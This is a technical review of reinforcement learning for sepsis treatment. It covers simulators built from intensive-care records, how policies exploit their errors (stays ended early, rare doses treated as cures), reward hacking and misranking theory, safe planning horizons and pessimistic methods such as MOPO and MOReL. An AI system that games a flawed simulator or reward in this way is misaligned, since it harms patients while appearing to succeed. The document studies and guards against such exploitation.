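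Ten of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps, mostly following the AI Clinician. To test the effect of step length, they ran the same procedure on 18,377 intensive-care stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The error of a network predicting the next set of measurements rose from 0.23 with one-hour steps to 0.44 with eight-hour steps. But predicting one hour ahead is easier, and a one-hour simulator needs eight predictions in a row to cover eight hours, so the lower error doesn't show that shorter steps make a better simulator.

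Sun and Tang also trained policies directly from the records, without a simulator, and estimated their value on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives. With the more stable of their two training methods, and test data in four-hour steps, the estimates were 94.9 for the one-, two- and four-hour policies and 94.4 for the eight-hour policy, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians. With test data in one-hour steps, the eight-hour policy did worst, at 93.3, but its confidence interval overlapped the others. Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours as the best and most stable overall. The evidence for this is modest, but it is enough to show that four-hour steps are used out of habit and not because evidence supports them.

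Missing measurements lead to further errors, because a simulator usually needs a number in every field. Sharma and colleagues carried the last value forward, then filled any gap at the start with the next value, and used the median if a patient had no values. Filling backwards puts a result into the record before anyone had measured it. If the first creatinine result arrives at four o'clock, after treatment, the noon state will contain it too, and the simulator can learn from information no doctor had at noon. The median makes an untested patient look typical, even though doctors often skip a test because the patient looks well. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) leaves the gaps empty and fits its model only to the measurements staff took. This avoids inventing values, but unlike MedDreamer, it doesn't treat a missing test as information.

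Finally, the model's equations may have the wrong form. A linear model may predict that each increase in vasopressor raises blood pressure by the same amount, even at doses where the real effect has levelled off. Gottesman, Liu and colleagues point out in *Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) that such a model can stay wrong even with unlimited data. The alternative is to find the most similar recorded case and predict that the same thing will happen next, which works well when the records contain many similar cases but fails without any.

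They illustrate this with a traveller crossing a map against a wind. The journey takes 40 steps under the policy they want to evaluate. A formula that leaves out the wind predicts 18. Copying recorded moves never gets the traveller to the destination, because the records don't cover the whole route. Switching between the two methods according to their estimated local error gives 31, which is better but still too optimistic, because the method falls back on the windless formula wherever there are no records.

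### A simulator that ended the stay early

A patient simulator also has to determine when a stay ends and whether the patient leaves alive. In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) trained three separate networks on sepsis patients from MIMIC. One predicted the next state from 46 measurements and one of 25 dose pairs. Another predicted whether the stay ended at that step, and the third predicted death or release from hospital.

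The termination network was right 97% of the time, but a program that always predicted "continue" would be right 94% of the time for an eighteen-step stay, because only the last step ends the stay. A network that wrongly ended 3% of the steps that should continue would cut short about 40% of eighteen-step stays. The outcome network was right 87% of the time. If 13% of patients died, a program that predicted survival for everyone would do equally well.

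An optimiser can exploit both networks together. The policy gets its reward for survival as soon as the termination network ends the stay and the outcome network predicts release. Every further step adds a chance of simulated death, and discounting makes a later reward worth less. So the best policy in the simulator moves the simulated patient as quickly as possible into a state where both predictions are favourable, whether or not a real patient in that state would be ready to go home.

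Kiani and colleagues trained policies in the simulator with three rewards. The first gave 15 points for survival and minus 15 for death. The policy's choices clustered around one treatment, and its episodes were very short. The second raised the 15 points to 1,000 and subtracted a penalty for stronger doses. The policy chose less extreme treatments, but in one version of the simulator it used even fewer distinct treatments, and the episodes still looked unrealistically short. The third returned to 15 points and added rewards for changes in SOFA and lactate, using the formula of Raghu and colleagues. The policy then used many more treatments, but the episodes remained very short.

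Kiani and colleagues suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments with good outcomes in the data, and that the termination network had overfitted too. The short episodes fit this explanation well, because they persisted under all three rewards. The single treatment could have another cause. They also suggested that a reward given only at the end provides too little guidance at each step, so the policy may have failed to learn. One could separate the explanations by checking the policy's simulated survival. If it was close to perfect, the policy had found a flaw in the simulator, but if it was no better than under random treatment, the training had failed.

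Changing the reward can remove a warning sign without repairing the simulator. The third reward made the treatments more varied, but the termination network was unchanged.

A later review, *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021), describes what seems to be a second case. GYMIC, a working sepsis simulator, has the 400-versus-4 problem. The review reports that some treatments occurred only a few times in its training data, always with a good outcome, so in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery. In real life, the review adds, the same treatments are risky and potentially very harmful.

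GYMIC and the Sepsis World Model are the same simulator, so the two papers count as one documented case. Liventsev and colleagues cite the Sepsis World Model paper for GYMIC and describe the same 46 measurements, 25 treatments and SOFA-and-lactate reward. They describe a simpler network than the final one in the original paper, so they may have had an earlier or partial version in mind. The project began as coursework, in which Kiani, Ding and Henderson built a sepsis simulator from MIMIC. Liventsev and colleagues also say that the overfitting occurred in the original experiments, but the original paper presents it only as a suspicion. The explanation is plausible, but neither paper reports testing it, for example by removing the rare treatments and training the policy again.

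The original paper also tried to fix a fault in how the simulator predicted the next state. A network trained to minimise its average squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. If half of a group of similar patients would rise to a pressure of 80 and half would fall to 50, it predicts 65 for all of them. No patient would have that pressure, and the simulator would never show the fall to 50. Kiani and colleagues replaced the single prediction with a mixture of probability distributions and drew each next state from it. When they replayed the clinicians' treatments, the average measurements came closer to the real ones. The policies were still unrealistic, so matching the records better under the clinicians' treatments did not make the simulator safe to optimise in.

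### Fitting for prediction or for decisions

Most groups first fit the simulator by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the parameters that make the recorded measurements most probable, and then search for a policy. If the simulator is too simple to match all the measurements, this procedure favours whatever improves the overall fit most, which may have little to do with treatment. For example, a small model might fit a steady, frequent measurement closely but miss the irregular changes in lactate that should alter the dose.

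Futoma and colleagues use a game to show that the model that best fits the data can produce a policy that fails. The player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. Each time, the player receives a noisy number that depends on where the tiger is and a more regular number that does not. A model with only two hidden states can follow only one of these numbers. Fitting by maximum likelihood produced a model that followed the more regular one, so the resulting policy failed.

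Their method, POPCORN, fits the simulator by maximising

L(θ) + λ V(π_θ),

where θ stands for the simulator's parameters and L is the log-likelihood of the recorded measurements. π_θ is the best policy according to that simulator, and V is an estimate of the policy's value, which they get by reweighting the recorded patients. The number λ sets how much decisions count. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary two-stage method, and a very large λ amounts to fitting for value alone.

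They compared the methods on a hand-built sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and eight treatments, where they could measure each policy's true value. Each method learned a model with five hidden states from 2,500 simulated patients, who were treated by a behaviour policy that chose the best treatment 86% of the time. Random treatment scored −0.72, on a scale where the bad ending is worth −1 and the good one +1, and the two-stage policy scored only slightly higher. POPCORN's policy did better. Fitting for value alone produced about as good a policy as POPCORN but a much worse model of the patients. All the learned policies did much worse than the best possible policy, and probably worse than the behaviour policy too. The experiment therefore supports POPCORN over two-stage fitting in a very small model, but not over usual care.

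Futoma and colleagues' work on 10,142 real intensive-care stays with low blood pressure gives a reason to care about likelihood even if fitting for value alone produces equally good treatments. The value-only model predicted blood pressures and urine outputs far outside anything in the data, with some errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods. Doctors can't check such a simulator against what they know about patients. It also did poorly when the researchers switched to a reward based on lactate, while POPCORN and the two-stage method handled the switch reasonably well.

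Including V also lets the search adjust the simulator itself until V looks good, whereas an optimiser in a fixed simulator can exploit only that simulator's existing errors. To prevent one form of this, Futoma and colleagues fitted the reward model separately, so that the procedure could not inflate V by predicting large rewards everywhere. On the real data, V was also so variable that they had to penalise policies whose estimate rested on too few patients, and they barred treatments that clinicians chose less than 3% of the time.

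A simulator fitted to one reward may not suit a team that wants to try several. Sharma and colleagues address this with *robust decision-focused* learning, published in 2024. Doctors give a range for the reward weights, and the method searches for the simulator whose policies do best on average across that range, while keeping performance under the current reward above a set level. This is possible because several simulators can lead to equally good treatment under one reward but very different treatment under another.

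In their main test, a simulator of brain tumours treated with the drug temozolomide stood in for real patients. They fitted simple linear models to this simulator in three ways and planned doses for different trade-offs between tumour size and side effects. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, treatment planned with the model fitted to a range of rewards shrank the tumour's diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the model fitted to one reward. For patients who could tolerate more doses, the reduction was about 50% with either model.

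The better decisions came with worse predictions. These are the root-mean-square errors for the next step.

| Predicted quantity | Fitted for accuracy | Fitted to one reward | Fitted to a range of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Growing tumour tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Dormant tumour tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged dormant cells | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

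The robust model's error for drug concentration was twelve times that of the accurate model. It overestimated the concentration late in treatment and when the level was already high. This acted as a safety margin, because it made the policy hold back the drug if side effects mattered. But Sharma and colleagues recommend linear models partly because doctors can inspect them. A doctor who inspected this one would see a false pattern of the drug building up over time, and might reject a useful model or, worse, believe the pattern.

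The method also had access to the true tumour simulator while fitting, which no hospital has for its patients. For 5,939 MIMIC-IV stays with low blood pressure, Sharma and colleagues had to estimate each policy's value from the records. The robust model again did best across the range of rewards, and the model fitted to one reward did much worse on others. This is encouraging, though the fitting maximised the same kind of estimate used to compare the models. In places the robust model also predicted the opposite of what happened to the average patient.

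Predictive accuracy seems the better starting objective for a simulator in which a policy will train on thousands of imagined stays, because the team can check it against real patients. Decision quality is worth adding when the model has to stay small, provided it is assessed over a range of rewards rather than one. Neither objective corrects for confounding, which Futoma and colleagues assume is absent. If confounding makes a useless dose look good in the records, a simulator that fits those records well will also make it look good.

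### Warning signs during training

Before training a policy, a team should run the clinicians' policy in the simulator and record survival, length of stay and the mix of treatments. If these differ from the patient records, the simulator needs repair. If they match but change sharply once optimisation starts, the following signs suggest that the policy is exploiting the simulator's errors.

- Simulated survival approaches 100%. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor might save some patients, but they are unlikely to save nearly all of those who died.
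- Episodes become very short. The team should read a sample of the final states and ask whether a doctor would discharge those patients. A simulator with a fixed number of steps can't show this sign.
- One treatment dominates, even for patients with very different needs. This can also mean that the policy has failed to learn, so it is worth checking alongside simulated survival.
- The policy often recommends doses that are rare in the records. For each recommendation, the team can count how many similar patients got that dose, and look first at those where the count is below ten or so.

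The team should track these signs from the start of training, since a policy may look sensible for a while before it begins to exploit a flaw in the simulator. The team can also raise the vasopressor dose in the simulator and check whether blood pressure changes in the right direction. None of the signs is certain to appear, and the policy that gives slightly too much fluid at every decision could show none of them.

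Splitting the records gives a more direct test for lucky cells. In the example with 200 states, each half of the data gets two of each cell's four rare-dose patients, and the simulator and policy are fitted to the first half. The optimiser will switch to the rare dose wherever both patients survived, in about 50 states, and predict 100% survival there. The second half contains 100 patients who got the rare dose in those same states, and only about 50 of them will have survived. Pooling the cells provides enough patients to expose the error, which no single cell could do. The test can't detect confounding, however, because doctors chose who got the rare dose in the same way in both halves.

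## Choosing how far ahead to plan

A simulator that predicts the next four hours well can be badly wrong about the third day, because each simulated step starts from the previous prediction. A team can limit the damage by planning less far ahead, which gives the later, less reliable steps less weight. But this also gives less weight to harms that take days to appear. Recent theory shows how badly a simulator with a given error can misrank treatments over a given number of steps, which helps a team choose how far ahead to plan.

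### Putting two policies in the wrong order

An optimiser needs only the correct ranking of policies to find the best one. If a simulator overestimated survival by ten percentage points under every policy, the optimiser would still find the best policy. Errors mislead it when they cause the reward or the simulator to put two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this misordering to define reward hacking, and a preprint, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), does the same for transition models.

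| | Hackable rewards | Exploitable models |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | Two rewards, R₁ and R₂ | Two transition models, T₁ and T₂ |
| What stays the same | The transition model | The reward |
| Condition, for some pair of policies π and π′ | J(π, R₁) > J(π′, R₁) but J(π, R₂) < J(π′, R₂) | J(π, T₁) > J(π′, T₁) but J(π, T₂) < J(π′, T₂) |

J is again the expected discounted sum of rewards. In practice, R₁ is what patients and clinicians want, R₂ is the written reward, T₁ is how real patients respond, and T₂ is the simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues compared an optimised policy only with usual care, but here any pair of policies counts, including two that nobody would use.

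Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order, though it creates some ties. A reward for cleaning only the attic can rank plans wrongly, because it places cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, leaving things out of a reward is therefore safe as long as everything omitted together matters no more than any single thing included. A sepsis reward that omits the gut, the fingers and the kidneys could easily fail that test, even if each omission looked minor.

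The preprint shows that for any pair of policies a simulator misranks, one can write a faulty reward that misranks the same pair on real patients. This reward gives credit for the states and treatments that occur more often under the worse policy. But a faulty reward can also cause misrankings that no simulator error could. For example, if the true reward counts doses of drug A and the faulty one counts doses of drug B, the faulty reward misranks "always give A" and "always give B". A simulator error couldn't cause this because the number of doses each policy gives doesn't depend on how patients respond.

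### Why almost every simulator is exploitable

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers any two models, provided neither gives every policy the same value. Unless the models rank all policies identically, they are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset. A policy here is a list of probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a high dose in a particular state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. This is true of the set of all policies and of the set of policies whose value is within some fixed margin of the best, so discarding poor policies first doesn't avoid the problem.

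The proof shows that when two models rank policies differently, the disagreement cannot be only a tie in one model, nor can it be limited to terrible policies that no optimiser would choose. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so two models that order policies the same way within one small region must order them the same way everywhere. A simulator that misranks two terrible policies must therefore also misrank some pair of nearly optimal ones.

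A simulator can correctly predict that two treatments help but wrongly predict that a policy change will save lives, because it misjudges their relative benefits. Suppose that raising the share of patients in some state who get a high vasopressor dose by one percentage point would save 3 more lives per 10,000, and the simulator predicts this correctly. Raising the share who get extra fluid by one point would save 1 more, but the simulator predicts 2. If a new policy lowers the vasopressor share by one point and raises the fluid share by two, the simulator predicts one extra survivor per 10,000 (−3 + 4), but one more patient actually dies (−3 + 2).

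Each model has a direction in which a small change of policy improves the outcome fastest. If the two directions differ, some change of policy raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. The models rank all policies in the same order if the directions match at every policy. If the simulator had doubled both benefits, to 6 and 2, its predictions would have been less accurate but the order would not have changed.

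Skalse and colleagues had proved the same result for rewards, and the new theorem includes theirs as a special case. Neither result shows that the misranking is large or that an optimiser will find it. In the example above, the loss is one patient in 10,000. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking, though Pan and colleagues found that it often does.

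### Choosing from a short list

If a hospital compares only twelve written protocols, the theorem doesn't apply, because the list contains no open subset. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever the true reward, there is a different, non-trivial reward that reverses no pair on the list. One way to find it is to change the true reward gradually into its negative. Two protocols have to tie before they swap places, so at the first tie the altered reward no longer distinguishes those two but has not reversed any pair. The 2026 preprint adds a condition that the original proof needed but did not state, which excludes lists where every protocol would tie at once.

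This argument fails for simulators. A transition model consists of probabilities, which can't be negative, so it has no opposite to move towards. A policy's value also depends on those probabilities in a nonlinear way. The preprint gives a counterexample with two patient states and three policies. The first policy earns the full reward in both states, the second in only one and the third in neither. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, so no second model can change the ranking without reversing the order of any two policies. The example is harmless because no simulator could misrank these policies. It shows only that the conditions that guarantee a safe alternative reward don't guarantee a safe alternative model. Whether other conditions would is an open question.

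The result for rewards is also of limited use, because a team would need to know the true ranking to recognise a safe reward. A finite list of policies can also be very long. With 750 states and 25 dose pairs, there are about 10¹⁰⁴⁸ policies that always give the same pair in the same state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the definition to a list of just two, the newly trained policy and the reference policy. A team then has to check only whether the reward ranks those two correctly, which it has some chance of doing.

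### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are almost unavoidable, the preprint asks when a team can rule out large ones. It calls two models *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap is more than ε in both. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, this cannot happen on any set of policies as long as 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

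- 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, the total weight that the discount factor γ gives to all steps. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.
- δ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, over every state and treatment. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If our patient's pressure has a 69% chance of ending above 65 and the simulator predicts 70%, the error is 0.01.
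- ε is the tolerance, measured in units of the largest reward for one step.

At ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon at ε = 1 | In four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 17 days |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 44 hours |
| 0.05 | 5.5 steps | 22 hours |
| 0.5 | 2.4 steps | 10 hours |

Sun and Tang trained their sepsis policies with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. At that horizon, the guarantee would require δ to be about 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

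The formula rests on a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. At each step, the simulator and reality agree on at least a share 1 − δ of the probability, so after t steps they still agree on at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. If everything outside this overlap goes as differently as possible, the simulator's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ),

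where h is the effective horizon. For two policies to be reversed by more than ε in both models, the errors in their two estimates must add up to more than 2ε, so B must exceed ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

Earlier versions of this bound counted the same misplaced probability at every step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, they give a maximum error of 495 on a scale that ends at 100, while Lobel and Parr's bound gives 83. Reward errors build up more slowly. At γ = 0.99, a reward that is wrong by 0.01 at every step shifts a policy's value by at most 1, but a δ of 0.01 can shift it by about 50.

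No one can improve on the bound without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. A stable patient earns 1 per step. Drug A always keeps her stable, while drug B has a 1% chance at each step of moving her permanently to a state that earns nothing. The simulator swaps the two drugs' effects. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, A is really worth 11 and B is worth 10, so an optimiser that picks B loses 1. With a horizon of 100 steps, A is worth 100 and B about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the bound is tight, improvements must come from how the simulator is trained, not from a better analysis of its errors.

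A discount factor never cuts planning off completely, but a hospital could do so by handing control back to its doctors after a set number of steps. Lobel and Parr also give a bound for this undiscounted case. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the same argument allows 14 steps, or 56 hours.

### What the tolerance means

If a policy earns up to 1 for each stable four-hour step, a tolerance of ε = 1 equals the reward for four stable hours. But Sun and Tang gave only one reward, at the end, for survival. If that reward is scaled to 1, every policy is within 1 of the best, so a tolerance of 1 does not rule out any of them.

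The team needs ε = 0.05 to rule out reversals of more than five percentage points of survival. With δ = 0.01, this cuts the safe horizon from 11 steps to 2.8, which is too cautious here because the formula allows for a reward at every step. The overlap gives a better bound on the error in simulated survival after t steps, 1 − 0.99ᵗ. This bound stays below five percentage points for five steps but reaches 16.5 by the end of our patient's 18 steps.

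The harm can exceed ε, because the definition counts a reversal only if the gap exceeds ε in both models. If the simulator slightly favours the worse policy, the bound allows a real loss of up to 2ε.

### An error nobody can measure

A team needs to know δ to use the safe horizon, but nobody knows δ for real patients. Held-out records show the simulator's average error on treatments that clinicians gave, whereas δ is its worst error on any treatment the policy could give. In the last section's example, the simulator predicted 100% survival for a rare dose that actually saved 50% of patients. That one error makes δ at least 0.5, however accurate the rest of the simulator is. Barring treatments that clinicians rarely chose would exclude such errors and so lengthen the safe horizon.

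Even ordinary cells contain too few patients. Suppose a treatment has only two outcomes and 70% of patients survive. With 20 patients, roughly the average per cell in the sepsis data with 750 states, the typical sampling error is about 0.1. A δ of that size gives a safe horizon of 4.2 steps, or 17 hours. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 would take 2,100 patients in that cell, and reducing it to 0.0001 would take 21 million. Confounding adds a further error that more patients would not remove.

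The theorem also assumes that the number of states and treatments is finite and that each state contains everything relevant to what happens next. It therefore does not cover simulators with a continuous latent state, such as MedDreamer, or patients whose charts omit what the doctor saw.

The guarantee no longer holds beyond the safe horizon, but planning that far ahead doesn't necessarily fail. The preprint compared its bound with actual reversals in small artificial examples with three states and γ = 0.9. A model with δ = 0.64 produced a largest reversal of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. A model with a larger error, δ = 0.81, produced a reversal of only 0.66, and one with δ = 0.14 produced none, though the bound allowed 5.58. δ can therefore be used to limit how large a reversal could be, but it is a poor predictor of the actual size.

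### What short planning leaves out

Too much fluid can raise our patient's blood pressure this afternoon and leave her struggling to breathe days later. Suppose a dose of fluid brings a benefit worth 1 now and a harm worth 3 after eighteen steps. With γ = 0.99, the harm counts for about 2.5 and the policy withholds the fluid. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the harm counts for 0.54 and the policy gives the fluid. This loss comes from short planning alone, so it would occur even in a perfect simulator. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study it in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

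The safe horizon doesn't protect against late harm, because it compares policies by their discounted value, both in the simulator and on real patients. A short horizon therefore makes the loss from model exploitation look smaller by adopting a goal that largely ignores late harm, which Pan and colleagues call an error of scope.

When survival is the only reward, a short planning horizon favours policies that end stays early. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a 25% chance of being discharged alive after five steps scores higher than certain survival after twenty. Shortening the horizon further would strengthen this incentive, which may have spoiled the Sepsis World Model.

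Short planning can still be the better choice when data are scarce. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the horizon used to find a policy, h, from the longer one used to judge it, h_eval. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy found with the learned model falls short of the best one by at most

(h_eval − h) + 2h² √( log(2|S||A||Π| / p) / 2n ),

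except with probability p. Here n is the number of records for each state and treatment, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and treatments, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h. The first term is the cost of ignoring the future and shrinks as h grows. The second is the cost of trusting the model. It grows with h, partly because a longer horizon gives the optimiser more policies to choose from and so more chances to fit noise.

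The formula explains why an intermediate horizon is often best, but we can't use it to choose one for sepsis. With 750 states, 25 dose pairs, 20 records for each combination of state and dose pair, and a planning horizon of 11 steps, the second term alone exceeds the largest loss possible at γ = 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. They judged every policy at γ = 0.99, but the discount factor that produced the best policies averaged less than 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. This best discount factor rose as they added data. Treating patients probably requires planning further ahead, because kidney damage, for example, may be permanent. In the random problems, each action can lead to any of half the states, so its effects soon fade.

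They suggest choosing the planning horizon by cross-validation, which a hospital could do as follows.

1. Divide the recorded steps into several parts and set one aside.
2. Fit a simulator to the rest and find the best policy for each of several discount factors.
3. Fit a second simulator to the part set aside, and use it to value every policy at the long horizon that matters to patients.
4. Repeat with each part in turn, and keep the discount factor with the best average.

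In their random problems, this came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. However, the estimates are biased with small samples, and cross-validation, like splitting the records, can't detect confounding. For sepsis, the valuation in the third step must also run long enough to include the late effects of fluid, or it will favour the same short-sighted policies.

A single horizon for all patients may be unnecessary. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around it, and reports more efficient learning. Planning could then extend several days ahead for a common kind of pneumonia but only a few hours for a rare combination of illnesses. The shorter horizon would leave patients with rare combinations least protected from late harm. This is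 one reason to consider pessimism, which lowers a policy's estimated value where there is little data.

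## Penalising predictions the data do not support

A pessimistic optimiser ranks treatments by a deliberately low estimate of their benefit, which falls further when the data contain fewer similar patients. In the dose example, 280 of 400 patients survived on the usual dose and all four survived on the rare one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed survival rate among n patients is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true rate with at least 95% probability.

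| Dose | Patients | Observed survival | Margin | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 400 | 1.000 × 280/400 = 0.700 | 0.068 | 0.632 |
| Rare | 4 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.321 |

The optimiser therefore picks the usual dose. In the version with 200 states, four patients are never enough for a rare dose to beat 0.632, so the policy gives the usual dose everywhere and real survival stays at 70% instead of falling to 64%. If 14 patients had taken the rare dose and all had survived, its lower estimate would be 0.637, which is high enough to change the choice. A dose that really saves half of patients would produce 14 survivors out of 14 in only one cell in 16,000.

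A margin on each survival rate is not enough when there are many decisions in a row, because an error at one step changes which states the patient reaches later. Two methods from 2020 extended the idea to whole courses of treatment. MOPO lowers the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain, and MOReL ends the simulated run there.

### A lower bound on the true value

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

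r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the simulator's error for state s and treatment a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then trains in the simulator as usual. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value in the simulator cannot exceed its value on real patients.

To see why, imagine a patient who starts in the simulator T̂ and switches to reality, T, after some number of steps. Switching one step later changes a single transition, which now comes from T̂ instead of T. The effect on her expected reward depends on

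G(s, a) = E[V(s′) under T̂] − E[V(s′) under T],

where V(s′) is the discounted reward that a real patient would go on to earn from the next state. Adding up these changes leads from a wholly real course to a wholly simulated one, so

J(π, T̂) − J(π, T) = γ E[ Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average on the right is over simulated runs.

Nobody knows V, but it has limits. If V cannot differ by more than c between any two states, then G is at most c times the simulator's error, and so at most c·u. Setting λ = γc gives

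J(π, T) ≥ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

A team can compute the right-hand side without treating anyone, because the states come from simulated runs. The optimiser may still choose policies that lead to states where the simulator is wrong, but these errors can't inflate the penalised score, because the penalty at each step is at least as large as any overestimate there.

The theoretical λ can make the penalty severe. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. If u measures error in the same way as δ in the last section, an error of 0.01 then reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for one step. If the only reward is 1 for survival, c is 1 and the same error reduces the reward by about 0.01.

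Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest penalised value, π̂, satisfies

J(π̂, T) ≥ J(π, T) − 2λ U(π)

for every policy π, where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u over simulated runs. For the clinicians' own policy U should be small, because the simulator learned from what they did, so the new policy should not do much worse than usual care. "Small" has to be very small, though. With a reward of 1 for survival and u = 0.01 at each of our patient's eighteen steps, the guarantee still allows survival to be 33 percentage points below the clinicians'.

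For neural networks, no known u is certain to cover the error. Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and a spread around it, and use the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the user to choose λ.

MOPO beat the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots that run, hop or walk. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The largest gain was from 9.7 to 63.3, although the higher score varied widely between training runs. The exception was a dataset from a hopping robot that included a million steps from a fully trained policy. On that dataset, the penalty reduced the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. This result is a concern for medicine because hospital records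 also come largely from experts. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that is already in the data.

A penalised policy can still do things that nobody in the records did. In another test, the records showed a robot running, but the new reward favoured jumping. MOPO's policy scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for a policy trained without the penalty.

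### Ending the run at unsupported treatments

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a hard cutoff. A detector marks a state and treatment as known only if it can guarantee that the simulator's error there is at most α. If the policy chooses an unknown treatment, the simulated patient moves to an artificial state called HALT, stays there for ever and earns −κ at every step. With α = 0.1 and the Hoeffding margin, a dose would need 185 patients to count as known, so the usual dose would qualify and the rare one would lead to HALT.

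Known treatments carry no penalty, even though the predictions for them may be wrong by up to α. The value in the pessimistic simulator is therefore only approximately a lower bound on the true value. It can exceed the true value by an amount proportional to α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the mix of starting patients.

How far the policy falls short of the best possible care depends partly on how soon the best policy would choose an unknown treatment. If our patient needs an undocumented dose in her first four hours, MOReL cannot learn that she needs it. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this limit applies to any method that learns from the records alone.

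HALT must also be worse than anything that can happen to a real patient. The theory ensures this by setting κ to the largest possible reward for one step. If HALT were milder than death, the policy could avoid the penalty for death by giving a dying simulated patient a treatment that nobody had tried. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the construction with a terminal reward of zero, which is pessimistic if every other reward is positive. If the reward were minus the SOFA score, zero would be the best possible result, and optimisation would favour unsupported doses.

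In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and treat a state and action as unknown when any two predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. They could run each policy in the true environment during training, so their robot experiments show model exploitation directly. Without a safeguard, performance on three of the four robots could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With MOReL, performance rose almost steadily, and the score in the pessimistic simulator never substantially exceeded the score in the true environment.

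MOReL's performance still depended on the quality of its data. On the hopping task, it scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy, but 2,354 with data from random actions.

Kidambi and colleagues report an average D4RL score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, with MOReL ahead on 8 of 12 datasets. In principle, MOPO's softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take one or two risky steps and then return to familiar states. But a large enough predicted reward can outweigh that penalty. If a simulator predicts that a rarely used dose always leads to recovery, MOReL's hard stop seems safer.

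### Using the patient's whole history

Both methods assume that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one, which Sharma and colleagues found to be false for patients with low blood pressure. *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and presents a pessimistic method designed specifically for dynamic treatment regimes. The method divides care into K decisions and fits a separate transition model for each. The model for decision k predicts the next state from the treatment aₖ and the history hₖ, which contains every earlier state and treatment. It can therefore distinguish a patient whose pressure has risen to 62 on a small vasopressor dose from one whose pressure has fallen to 62 on a large dose.

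The method has five steps.

1. Fit the transition models P̂ₖ by maximum likelihood.
2. Average the known reward formula over the predicted next states to get r̂ₖ, the expected reward at decision k.
3. Calculate an uncertainty Γₖ(hₖ, aₖ) for each history and treatment.
4. Replace the reward with r̃ₖ = r̂ₖ − c̃ₖΓₖ.
5. Search in the simulator for the policy with the highest total of r̃ₖ.

Γₖ must be at least the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true next-state probabilities. This must hold for every history and treatment at once, with probability at least 1 − q. The bounds for all K decisions then hold together with probability at least 1 − Kq. With q = 0.05, this lower limit is 85% for three decisions and 10% for eighteen.

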